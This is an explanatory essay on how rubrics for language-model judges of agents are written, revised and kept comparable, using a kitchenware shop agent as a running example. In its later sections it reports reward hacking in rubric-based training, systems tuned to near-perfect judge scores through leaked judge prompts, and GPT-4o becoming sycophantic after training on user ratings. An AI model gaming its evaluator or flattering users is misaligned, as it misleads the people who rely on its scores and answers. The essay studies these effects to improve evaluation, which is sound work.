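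A better example comes from the dungeon game *MiniHack*. After two rounds of changes to its prompt, an agent that met several giant rats retreated into a corridor to fight them one at a time, and AutoLibra added a criterion for handling giant rats. Reviewers could hardly have praised this tactic before an agent used it, although a good player might have recommended it in advance.

### Turning expert critique into rubrics

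Comments are more useful when they are detailed. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals. Each person compared three models' answers to questions about companies, chose the best, and explained what they liked and what they would improve. A model then mapped the comments onto an existing rubric, keeping or strengthening the old criteria and adding new ones only where the comments raised something it didn't cover.

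The result was five broad dimensions: depth, clarity and brevity, organisation, summaries and comparison tables, and citations. Most experienced editors could have written this list without a survey. Almost a third of the suggestions for improvement were blank or no longer than five words. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that showing the answers side by side may have drawn attention to layout. The professionals also judged some questions outside their specialisms.

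The critiques added detail to the familiar headings. For example, the right length for an answer can depend on the question, so a fixed word limit wouldn't work. But the model also added expectations that may be sensible but that the professionals hadn't stated, such as comparisons with a company's competitors. In the follow-up survey, professionals rated answers revised with the critiques 7.33 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.87 for the originals. The survey didn't test whether a judge with the new rubric would catch more failures.

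*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a rubric captures what reviewers care about, using comments attached to particular passages. A model drafts a rubric from the comments, uses it to predict what a reviewer would write about a passage, and compares the prediction with the real comment. If the reviewer raised something the rubric lacks, the model adds a criterion. It can also split a criterion that is too broad or clarify when one applies.

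Across nine tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the comments on new documents and scored its own predictions from 0 to 10 for how well they captured the real comments. The average was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with a first-draft rubric and 4.93 after refinement, so most of the benefit came from having a rubric at all. In seven tasks, a model had written the documents and the comments came from an existing rubric, which makes a rubric easier to recover. On the two tasks with natural comments, the full method raised the score from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals. The gain for proposals was smaller than the variation between runs without a rubric.

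### Criteria from the task itself

In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) advise against writing criteria before seeing how a system fails. They argue that a language model can fail in endless ways, so a team that tries to imagine them will waste effort on problems that never occur. They make an exception for known constraints, such as a rule never to mention competitors. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) calls writing a rubric before looking at data a common mistake. Szymanski and colleagues propose a conflicting workflow, in which experts write criteria first so that the outputs can't influence them.

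People can foresee many criteria from a task description alone. For *RubricBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had annotators write criteria from the instructions for 1,147 comparisons between two answers, without seeing either answer. Some of the criteria were implicit. A walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request doesn't mention them. Judges chose the better answer 27 percentage points more often with these rubrics than with model-generated ones. The researchers had selected pairs in which length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary answers.

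Models can also propose criteria in advance, but they tend to choose the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that generated rubrics favour surface features, such as format and length, and neglect safety and whether a task is feasible. In one test they cite, poorly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric.

Rubrics that experts wrote for similar tasks might help fill the gaps. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) found that simply reusing them doesn't reliably improve generated rubrics. It proposes grouping old criteria by the requirement they test, such as staying within a budget, so that a model can look up requirements instead of similar-sounding tasks.

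### EvalAgent and advice on the web

*EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) searches published advice for implicit criteria. If someone requests an academic talk on coffee and research productivity, the system searches for advice on academic talks rather than on coffee, using questions such as "What are the key components of an academic talk?" A model rates the pages it finds for expertise and relevance, keeps the best five for each question, and extracts their advice. It then combines the answers, rewrites them as criteria for the request, and ranks them by relevance. One criterion for the coffee talk was to focus on big-picture questions.

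Annotators considered 58% of the web criteria obvious, compared with 78% of those from a model prompted directly. But they rated the web criteria slightly less useful, at 2.46 versus 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 3. Some web criteria were impossible to meet, such as one that required charts from a model that could write only text.

To measure rubric recall, Wadhwa and colleagues checked how many human criteria each method had found on three sets of writing tasks.

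| Source of criteria | Average number per task | Human criteria found |
|---|---|---|
| **Web advice only** | 25 | 50% |
| **Model prompted for 30** | 30 | 62% |
| **Model prompted for 60** | 60 | 69% |
| **Web advice and model combined** | 55 | 74% |

Web advice alone covered fewer of the human criteria than prompting a model did, but the combined list covered more than a model's list of 60. The system used GPT-4o-mini, and current models may be able to produce much of that advice without looking it up.

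In one of the three sets, the human criteria came from people who wrote their own requests, read a model's answers and criticised them. The combined lists, which the system wrote without seeing the answers, contained 74% of these criteria as well. This suggests that people could foresee many of the complaints about ordinary writing.

However, the matching was generous. For one task, a human criterion was that an answer should be complete and give details about activities. This counted as found because the list mentioned outdoor activities, local cultural activities and descriptive language, though an answer could include all three and still be incomplete.

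### The coverage-selection gap

A model that generates enough criteria will produce most of the ones an expert would want, along with many others. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measured how hard it is to pick out the right ones. Its tasks came from due diligence, in which lawyers and advisers examine a company's documents before a deal. Each task had 5 to 17 documents, and the experts' rubrics had 58 to 73 criteria.

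The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol search the documents in several ways. It proposed criteria freely, went through the contracts clause by clause, followed names across documents, and checked whether stated facts appeared where they should. It also went back over its criteria to restore missing figures and references. For example, such a search could find that a report mentions seven staff retention awards worth $1.85 million but the schedule lists six worth $1.775 million. A good criterion would require the reviewer to flag the difference.

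On four held-out test tasks, the resulting pools averaged 390 criteria and contained 87.6% of the experts' criteria. Each new search method had added six to ten percentage points of recall, while generating more criteria with the same methods added at most 1.5 points.

A rubric with 390 criteria is too long for most purposes, so the researchers ranked the criteria automatically. They compared this ranking with one built by using the experts' rubric as an answer key and repeatedly choosing the criterion that matched the most expert criteria not yet covered.

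| Criteria kept | Found by automatic ranking | Found with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| **30** | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| **60** | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| **200** | 72.2% | 87.6% |

With 60 criteria, the gap is 52.7 percentage points. The criteria were in the pool, but the ranking put many of them too low.

The ranking relied on recurrence. Each criterion's score was its average similarity in meaning to its five nearest neighbours in the pool:

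s(c) = (1/5) × Σ similarity(c, c′)

where the sum runs over the five neighbours c′. A criterion scores high if the pool contains several others like it.

Suppose the shop's pool contains six versions of "is polite", such as "greets the customer warmly" and "uses a friendly tone", but only one criterion about charges. Each version of politeness has five close neighbours, so all six rank above the criterion about charges. A developer who kept the top six would have the same requirement six times. The sixth version adds almost nothing to the other five, but the formula doesn't account for this because it scores each criterion separately.

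Recurrence also reflects how readily a model generates a requirement. One that depends on a single line in a schedule may appear only once, even if a lot of money is at stake. Still, the score ranked a criterion that matched the experts' rubric above one that didn't about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. Two attempts to have a language model remove the less useful criteria made the lists worse.

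The counts in error analysis are more meaningful than recurrence in a pool because they show how often an agent fails in a particular way. They don't measure how serious the failure is.

The exact figures are uncertain. Only four tasks were held out, all from the same field. The model that generated the criteria also decided which of them matched the experts', and nobody checked its decisions by hand. With the answer key, ten generated criteria matched 44.5% of an average of 62 expert criteria, so each matched nearly three on average. Either the generated criteria combined several requirements, which makes them harder for a judge to apply, or the model accepted loose matches. Neither possibility would explain the large difference between the two rankings, which used the same pool and the same matches.

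### Foreseeing failures and observing them

AutoLibra's best feedback coverage (88%) can't be compared with the pool's rubric recall (87.6%). Feedback coverage requires the judge to reach the same verdict as a reviewer on a particular run, while rubric recall requires only that a criterion be on the list. Neither figure measures how many real failures a judge would catch, and none of these studies tested both methods on the same runs.

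The evidence suggests that Husain and Shankar overstate how unpredictable failures are. Task descriptions, professional advice and supporting documents can reveal a large share of what people want. These sources help most with requirements that follow from the purpose of the task, such as accessible routes for elderly walkers or the correct charge for a kettle.

Husain and Shankar have a stronger argument about effort. Someone has to choose among hundreds of plausible criteria, and they can learn which ones an agent will break from transcripts, not from the task description. The shop could generate a long list in advance, have a judge apply all of it to a few hundred runs, and ask a person to review the criteria that runs often fail. Some of those failures would be false alarms, but the person would have a much shorter list to review.

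*Rubricon* (2026) describes a method along these lines for rubrics that judge single answers. The method drafts five rubrics from the task and keeps the one that best separates strong answers from weak ones. It then generates answers meant to satisfy that rubric, looks for remaining defects, and turns them into new criteria. It also removes criteria that evasive or weak answers can satisfy. For the shop, this would mean writing runs that are polite and answer the question, then looking for what could still be wrong with them. This could well reveal the toaster error before it affected a customer.

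Examples of behaviour also help to make a general criterion precise enough to apply. An agent that announces a new plan and carries on with the old one fails the criterion "Does what it says it will do", but a judge may not check for this without an example. When Zhu and colleagues removed the examples of good and bad behaviour from AutoLibra's criteria, feedback coverage fell by up to 30%. Other criteria depend on preferences that people may form only when they see the outputs, such as how many common nouns to tolerate in a list of names.

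Choosing criteria by how often runs break them can miss failures that are rare but serious. A few hundred ordinary orders may include no customer with a dairy allergy, so no run would break a criterion about allergens, and the criterion would seem unnecessary. For such failures, a team has to rely on what it can foresee, and stage the situation to find out whether the agent would handle it.

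## Revising criteria without losing comparability

When the kitchenware shop's developers add a criterion about charges, their judge can catch the toaster error, but its scores are no longer comparable with last month's. If they keep the old rubric so that scores stay comparable, the judge still passes overcharges, along with any new kind of failure that appears as the agent changes. A team faces this conflict until its criteria settle, if they ever do.

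Freezing a rubric has benefits. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) converts a rubric into a locked specification, which the judge applies to every output. On four benchmarks, this method's scores agreed with human scores better than its competitors' did in most settings, and changed less when the researchers reworded the rubric or reordered its criteria. But the team can't add a criterion about charges to a locked specification, so it will eventually need a new version.

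### Regrading stored transcripts

Suppose the shop's judge makes no errors and passes a run only if it meets every criterion. In May, 60 of 1,000 runs give a wrong delivery date and another 40 overcharge the customer. The rubric has no criterion for charges, so the shop reports a pass rate of 94%. In June, the developers add one. Of that month's 1,000 runs, 50 give a wrong date and another 30 overcharge, so the shop reports 92%. The pass rate falls by two percentage points, although the agent makes fewer errors of both kinds.

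To find out why, the developers can grade both months' transcripts under both versions of the rubric.

| | May runs | June runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Old rubric** | 94% | 95% |
| **New rubric** | 90% | 92% |

Each row shows how the agent changed, and each column shows the effect of the new criterion. The reported fall combines the two:

92 − 94 = (92 − 90) + (90 − 94) = 2 − 4

The agent improved by two points, and the new criterion lowered the score by four. Under the old rubric, the agent improved by only one point because that rubric gives no credit for fewer overcharges. The developers can publish the whole table once and then continue with the new rubric.

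The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, that applies a new scorer to stored logs without running the agent again. The user can overwrite the old log or create a new one, but only creating a new one keeps the old and new scores in separate files.

If the shop has also stored the judge's answer on each criterion, the judge needs to check the May runs only for overcharges. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that placing the same check in a longer or shorter checklist changed 2.1% to 3.5% of a judge's answers, while simply rerunning the judge changed up to 3.2%. Checklist length may have a larger effect on long coding transcripts, where judges lose accuracy when they check several criteria at once.

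Regrading the May transcripts works only if they contain the payment records. Without those records, the judge can't decide whether the agent overcharged anyone. The developers also need human labels for the new criterion, because the judge's accuracy on delivery dates doesn't show how well it checks charges. If they add test scenarios, they have to run the old agent on those scenarios, since no stored transcript shows what it would have done.

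*LegalScope* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, went through three versions of its rubric. The first was so lenient that scores bunched at the top. The second was strict enough to fix this but penalized ordinary omissions too heavily. The third kept a high standard for the top score of 4 and gave partial credit below it. An answer that scored 0 for identifying the legal constraints could now earn up to 2 for its argument, whereas the second version had forced the argument score to 0 as well. The researchers chose the final rubric after seeing how the earlier ones affected scores. This is a sensible way to calibrate a scale, but it means that a score of 3 has no fixed meaning across versions.

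### Keeping the judge fixed

The table separates the two effects only if the same judge fills all four cells. If the shop switched to a newer model in June, judge drift would also affect the comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends that both versions first score a fixed set of anchor items, which takes about 200 calls, and links each result to a response:

- If scores have shifted but the items keep their order, the team can correct for the shift.
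- If items have changed places, no formula can convert old scores into new ones, so the new judge must rescore the old outputs.
- If most scores have collapsed onto a single value, the team should not use the new judge.

The anchors must resemble the real work. Google's Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, but by only 0.11 on a wider pool of proposals, a difference that could be chance.

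Even a small set of anchors helps. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a check with 20 anchor essays caught four of five version changes that had shifted the scores. The researchers also lost access to one model during the study when its provider restricted it. A team that waits too long to compare two judges may lose access to one of them.

### How RuHarness revises its criteria

One way to keep results comparable is to measure progress with a fixed test and use changing criteria only for diagnosis. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, do this in RuHarness, a system for improving an agent's harness. The harness is the software around the language model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and decides when it stops. The benchmark's scoring stays fixed, while the criteria can change in every round.

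In each round of RuHarness, the agent attempts a set of tasks. A model writes a report on each failed run, looks for patterns across tasks, and turns them into criteria. A judge that doesn't know which runs succeeded then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable in every run. RuHarness rejects a new criterion if the judge marks it not applicable in more than 80% of cases, if no failed run violates it, or if nearly all runs violate it, including successful ones. The rest enter a cycle of four states.

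| State | Role | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| **Probation** | On trial | Active once violations predict failure; retired after four rounds without a violation |
| **Active** | Can guide changes to the harness | Dormant if the violation rate stays below 5%, or if the criterion increasingly doesn't apply, for three rounds; retired if violations predict failure only weakly for three rounds |
| **Dormant** | Monitored but not used | Active again if the violation rate reaches 15%; retired after four rounds |
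| **Retired** | Out of use | Stays retired |

RuHarness ranks the active criteria by a utility score:

U = D + 0.5C + P + 0.5N − 0.5R

Suppose the agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, and one criterion requires it to check that its output file exists.

| | Violated | Satisfied | Not applicable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failed runs** | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| **Successful runs** | 6 | 44 | 10 | 60 |

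- **D (discrimination)** is the violation rate in failed runs minus the rate in successful runs, leaving out runs where the criterion doesn't apply: 20/35 − 6/50 = 0.45.
- **C (coverage)** is the share of all failed runs that violate the criterion: 20/40 = 0.50.
- **P (predictive validity)** is how much a violation raises the failure rate above the average for runs where the criterion applies: 20/26 − 35/85 = 0.36.
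- **N (novelty)** is the share of failed runs that violate this criterion and no other. If there are four, N is 4/40 = 0.10.
- **R (redundancy)** is the greatest overlap with any other criterion. It divides the number of runs that violate both by the number that violate at least one. Suppose it is 0.30.

The utility is then 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.05 − 0.15, or 0.96. As the harness improves, fewer runs violate the criterion, so its coverage falls and another criterion can have a higher utility.

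With few runs, a useless criterion could score well by luck. RuHarness therefore estimates the range of utilities consistent with the counts, and ranks each criterion by a value near the bottom of its range. The top ten criteria guide up to three proposed changes to the harness. RuHarness adopts the best of these only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by more than five percentage points.

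On office tasks, an early criterion required the agent to run the scripts it wrote. Later criteria required it to find out why a script had failed and then to confirm that the output file existed under the right name.

### What the held-out results show

On held-out tasks, which play no part in improving the harness, RuHarness averaged 53.7% with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method and 44.2% for the original agent. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 38.0%, 32.7% and 24.5%. The test sets are small, with 36 to 100 tasks in each of five fields, so RuHarness's 5.6-point lead with Qwen in software engineering amounts to two tasks. But RuHarness led on average with both models, and it stayed ahead when the researchers repeated two of the comparisons three times.

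When the researchers froze the initial criteria, Qwen's held-out average fell to 44.4%, about the same as the original agent's and slightly below the 45.8% it reached without criteria. On office tasks, the frozen criteria matched a shrinking share of failures over time. This is fairly direct evidence that frozen criteria become less useful as an agent changes.

These results measure how well the criteria help improve an agent. They don't show whether a judge using the criteria would agree with people, because no people graded the runs. RuHarness also selects criteria that predict the benchmark's verdict, so it tends to discard criteria for things the benchmark doesn't check. If the shop's benchmark didn't check payments, runs with overcharges could count as successes, and a criterion about charges would have little chance of leaving probation.

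Even with a benchmark that checked payments, RuHarness might drop the overcharging criterion. The agent overcharged customers in 4% of the May runs, below the 5% limit. At that rate, the criterion would become dormant after three rounds and retire four rounds later. This makes sense for deciding what to fix next, but a shop that wants to know whether it is overcharging people needs to keep checking. A team that adopts this scheme for evaluation should exempt criteria for serious failures from retirement.

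### When revision makes a rubric worse

A revised rubric can pass the usual tests and still be worse than the original. The rewordings in *When Rubrics Backfire* cut a judge's accuracy by up to 27.9%. They also biased models trained on the judge's labels, so correcting the rubric afterwards would not be enough to repair those models.

Asking a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguity can accidentally do similar damage. Asgari and colleagues tested this with an agent that inspects invented cloud computing systems and reports their security weaknesses. A report passed only if it met every check. The original human-written rubric passed 97% of the correct reports. After Claude Opus 5.5 revised it four times, it passed 6% in one trial and 11% in another. Opus had added requirements that the task never mentioned, such as advice on how to fix each weakness.

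The opposite happened with a rubric that a model had revised using 36 labelled reports. It included an open-ended check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. This check caught all 12 reports that left out a weakness the rubric's author hadn't foreseen. Opus removed it in nearly every case, calling it vague in one note, and the share of these reports caught fell to 25% in one trial and 8% in another.

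To see what the revisions had removed, the researchers divided responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks it failed, so if a report failed two checks, each got half. A check's total over flawed reports is its credit for catching them, and its total over correct reports is its blame for false alarms. This split is the Shapley value, a game theory rule for sharing a result among those who produced it. Of the 186 checks that the revisions deleted, 78 had each been the only check to catch at least one flawed report, and only two had caused any false alarms.

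Testing a revision on labelled examples helps but isn't sufficient. One revision changed no verdicts on the labelled reports but cut the share of correct reports that passed from 96% to 71% on other systems. The best safeguard protected checks that came from people or from labelled examples, and used the credit and blame scores to block harmful deletions and additions. It kept nine of ten series of revisions within five points of their starting quality.

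Every judge and reviser in the study was a Claude model. The security reports were artificial, but the result also held on answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. Two rounds of unsupervised review cut the pass rate for faithful answers from 71% to 48%, while the combined safeguard kept it at 71%.

Credit scores, like RuHarness's utility, undervalue checks for rare failures, so Asgari and colleagues recommend keeping at least two labelled examples of every rare flaw.

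### Systems that adapt to their judge

Even if the judge and rubric never change, the systems they evaluate do. Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that this will undermine the usual way of checking judges against people in information retrieval, where systems search documents and use them to write answers. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people on existing systems, and developers then build the same kind of judge into new systems, for example to choose the best search results. The new systems produce outputs that the judge scores highly, so its agreement with people on the old systems no longer shows that it can grade the new ones.

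Dietz, Zendel and colleagues measured this effect in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025). They had a judge called Umbrela reorder the search results of systems from a 2024 competition. When Umbrela graded the reordered results, it disagreed with people about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the share before the reordering. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on Umbrela's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 on people's grades.

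In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately tuned a system to score well with an automated judge. The system could get nearly perfect scores when the judge's prompt or the facts the judge checked for had leaked or were predictable. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used programs that reorder search results as judges. Each program rated its own results highest, followed by those of related programs.

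Training a model against a rubric can improve the qualities the rubric lists at the expense of those it leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with the medical rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The qualities that got worse included relevance and conciseness.

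Dietz concludes that each round of evaluation needs new human judgments of the current systems. Other safeguards, such as using several judges, would eventually fail because developers could build those into their systems too.

The argument is weaker when a system does not itself use the judge that grades it. Adaptation can also be real improvement. Dietz acknowledges that Umbrela's reordering produced better results according to human assessors. The effect of training also varies by task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training for medical consultations raised rubric coverage by five points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28 points. In dialogue and writing, however, two judges that saw no rubric both preferred the trained model.

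A second judge can also detect some of the damage without new human labels. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) had a stronger model from another family regrade answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably adapting to its training judge. A constant bias in either judge can't produce that pattern. But the researchers note that the stronger judge's scores aren't ground truth, and both judges may overlook the same things.

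Human judgement is easier to build into a system than Dietz suggests. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, and the model became sycophantic. New human judgements help because the system hasn't yet adapted to them and because the people making them see what current systems do. These judgements would provide little protection if the people making them only wanted to be pleased.

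Old human labels can still help detect judge drift, but they can't show how accurately the judge scores an agent that has since learned to satisfy the rubric.

### How many transcripts people need to read

If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, a random sample of n transcripts contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in a fraction p of runs, a sample needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) transcripts, which is roughly 3/p when the failure is rare. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs requires about 300 transcripts.

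Readers also miss failures in the runs they read. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two annotators looked for the mistake in 30 failed runs. One found no mistake in 11 runs and the other found none in seven, so they missed 30% on average. If a reader notices a failure with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

| Failure rate | Transcripts for a 95% chance | If readers notice 70% of failures |
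|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 29 | 42 |
| **5%** | 59 | 85 |
| **1%** | 299 | 427 |
| **0.1%** | 2,995 | 4,279 |

The last column assumes that readers miss failures at random. In that case, a second reader does more good by reading new transcripts than by rereading the same ones. But if the first reader never compares the payment with the basket, reading more transcripts won't help that reader find the problem, while a second reader might notice it at once.

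Choosing transcripts that are more likely to contain failures can save a lot of reading. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, selected customer service runs using signs that software can detect with little computation, such as customers rephrasing a request, failed tool calls and repeated actions. Three annotators, who didn't know how each run had been chosen, found 82% of these runs informative, compared with 74% of long conversations and 54% of a random sample. A run counted as informative if it gave a developer an idea for improving the agent, so the figures don't show how many new kinds of failure each method found. The annotators agreed only moderately, and a model played the customers.

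Disagreement between models can guide reviewers in the same way. *EviSearch* (2026) fills tables with data from clinical trials and sends entries to reviewers when its agents disagree. These were 15.6% of the entries and contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of randomly chosen entries raised it to only 93.0%. The other 60% of the errors were not reviewed because they were in entries on which the agents agreed.

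Targeted sampling therefore works best for failures that leave a sign. If an overcharge occurs in 1% of all runs but in 5% of those with a complaint, a reader needs about 59 transcripts with complaints, instead of 299 random ones, for a 95% chance of finding at least one overcharge. If customers don't notice the extra toaster on their bill, transcripts with complaints are no more useful than random ones and may be less so. hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* describes similar blind spots in other methods. For example, a model that flags likely failures tends to flag the kinds it can already detect. The guide recommends including some random transcripts in every batch.

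The random transcripts are also the simplest way to estimate how common a failure is. A batch selected from complaints would make the shop's agent look much worse than it is.

### Dividing the work between judges and people

An automated judge can apply the current criteria to every run, regrade old runs when the rubric changes, and search for more examples of a failure that someone has described. People are most useful where the judge has no criterion to apply or has proved unreliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that people first review about 100 transcripts without a ready-made judge, which would impose someone else's categories, and then concentrate on new kinds of failure, ambiguous or consequential cases, and areas where the judge performs poorly.

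For the shop, a developer could read a random batch of runs each month, grade each run overall before seeing the judge's verdicts, and investigate every bad run that the judge passed. If a bad run reveals a missing criterion, the developer adds it to a new version of the rubric, labels some examples, and has the judge regrade the previous month's runs. A model can propose other edits, but any that add a requirement or remove one that came from a person need the developer's approval.

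The main argument for more automation is that it saves time. Reading 300 transcripts at five minutes each takes 25 hours, and finding a failure that occurs in one run per thousand would take ten times as long. A model can read every transcript. Models can also do much of the error analysis. AutoTraceGT, for example, recovered most of the failure types on experts' lists.

Models can also test proposed criteria. In Yang, Pan and colleagues' *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a model writes an answer that meets a new criterion, then edits it to break the criterion. It also writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, then edits that answer to comply. The system adds the criterion only if the complying answer is better in both pairs. This can eliminate a rule that a maths answer must use at least two steps, because adding a second step to a good one-step answer doesn't improve it. When the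 researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench, one model identified the better rubric 91% of the time by comparing such answers, but only 40% of the time by reading the rubrics.

A model that both writes the answers and compares them may apply the same mistaken standard twice. Asgari and colleagues saw this when they had a model write test reports to check its own rubric. The judge's verdicts matched the model's intended ones on at least 71 of 72 tests in every round, but the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports. The model had included unnecessary advice in its examples of good reports. A single revision based on 36 labelled reports raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to over 80%.

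That result suggests that people can contribute a lot without reading much, as long as their labels are independent of the model's standard. Finding rare failures still requires just as many transcripts, but a team can measure how much it depends on human readers to find them. It can have a model search every transcript for failures, then have people read a random sample without seeing the model's list. If they find nothing new in 300 transcripts, the team can be 95% confident that failures people would notice but the model misses occur in at most about 1% of runs.
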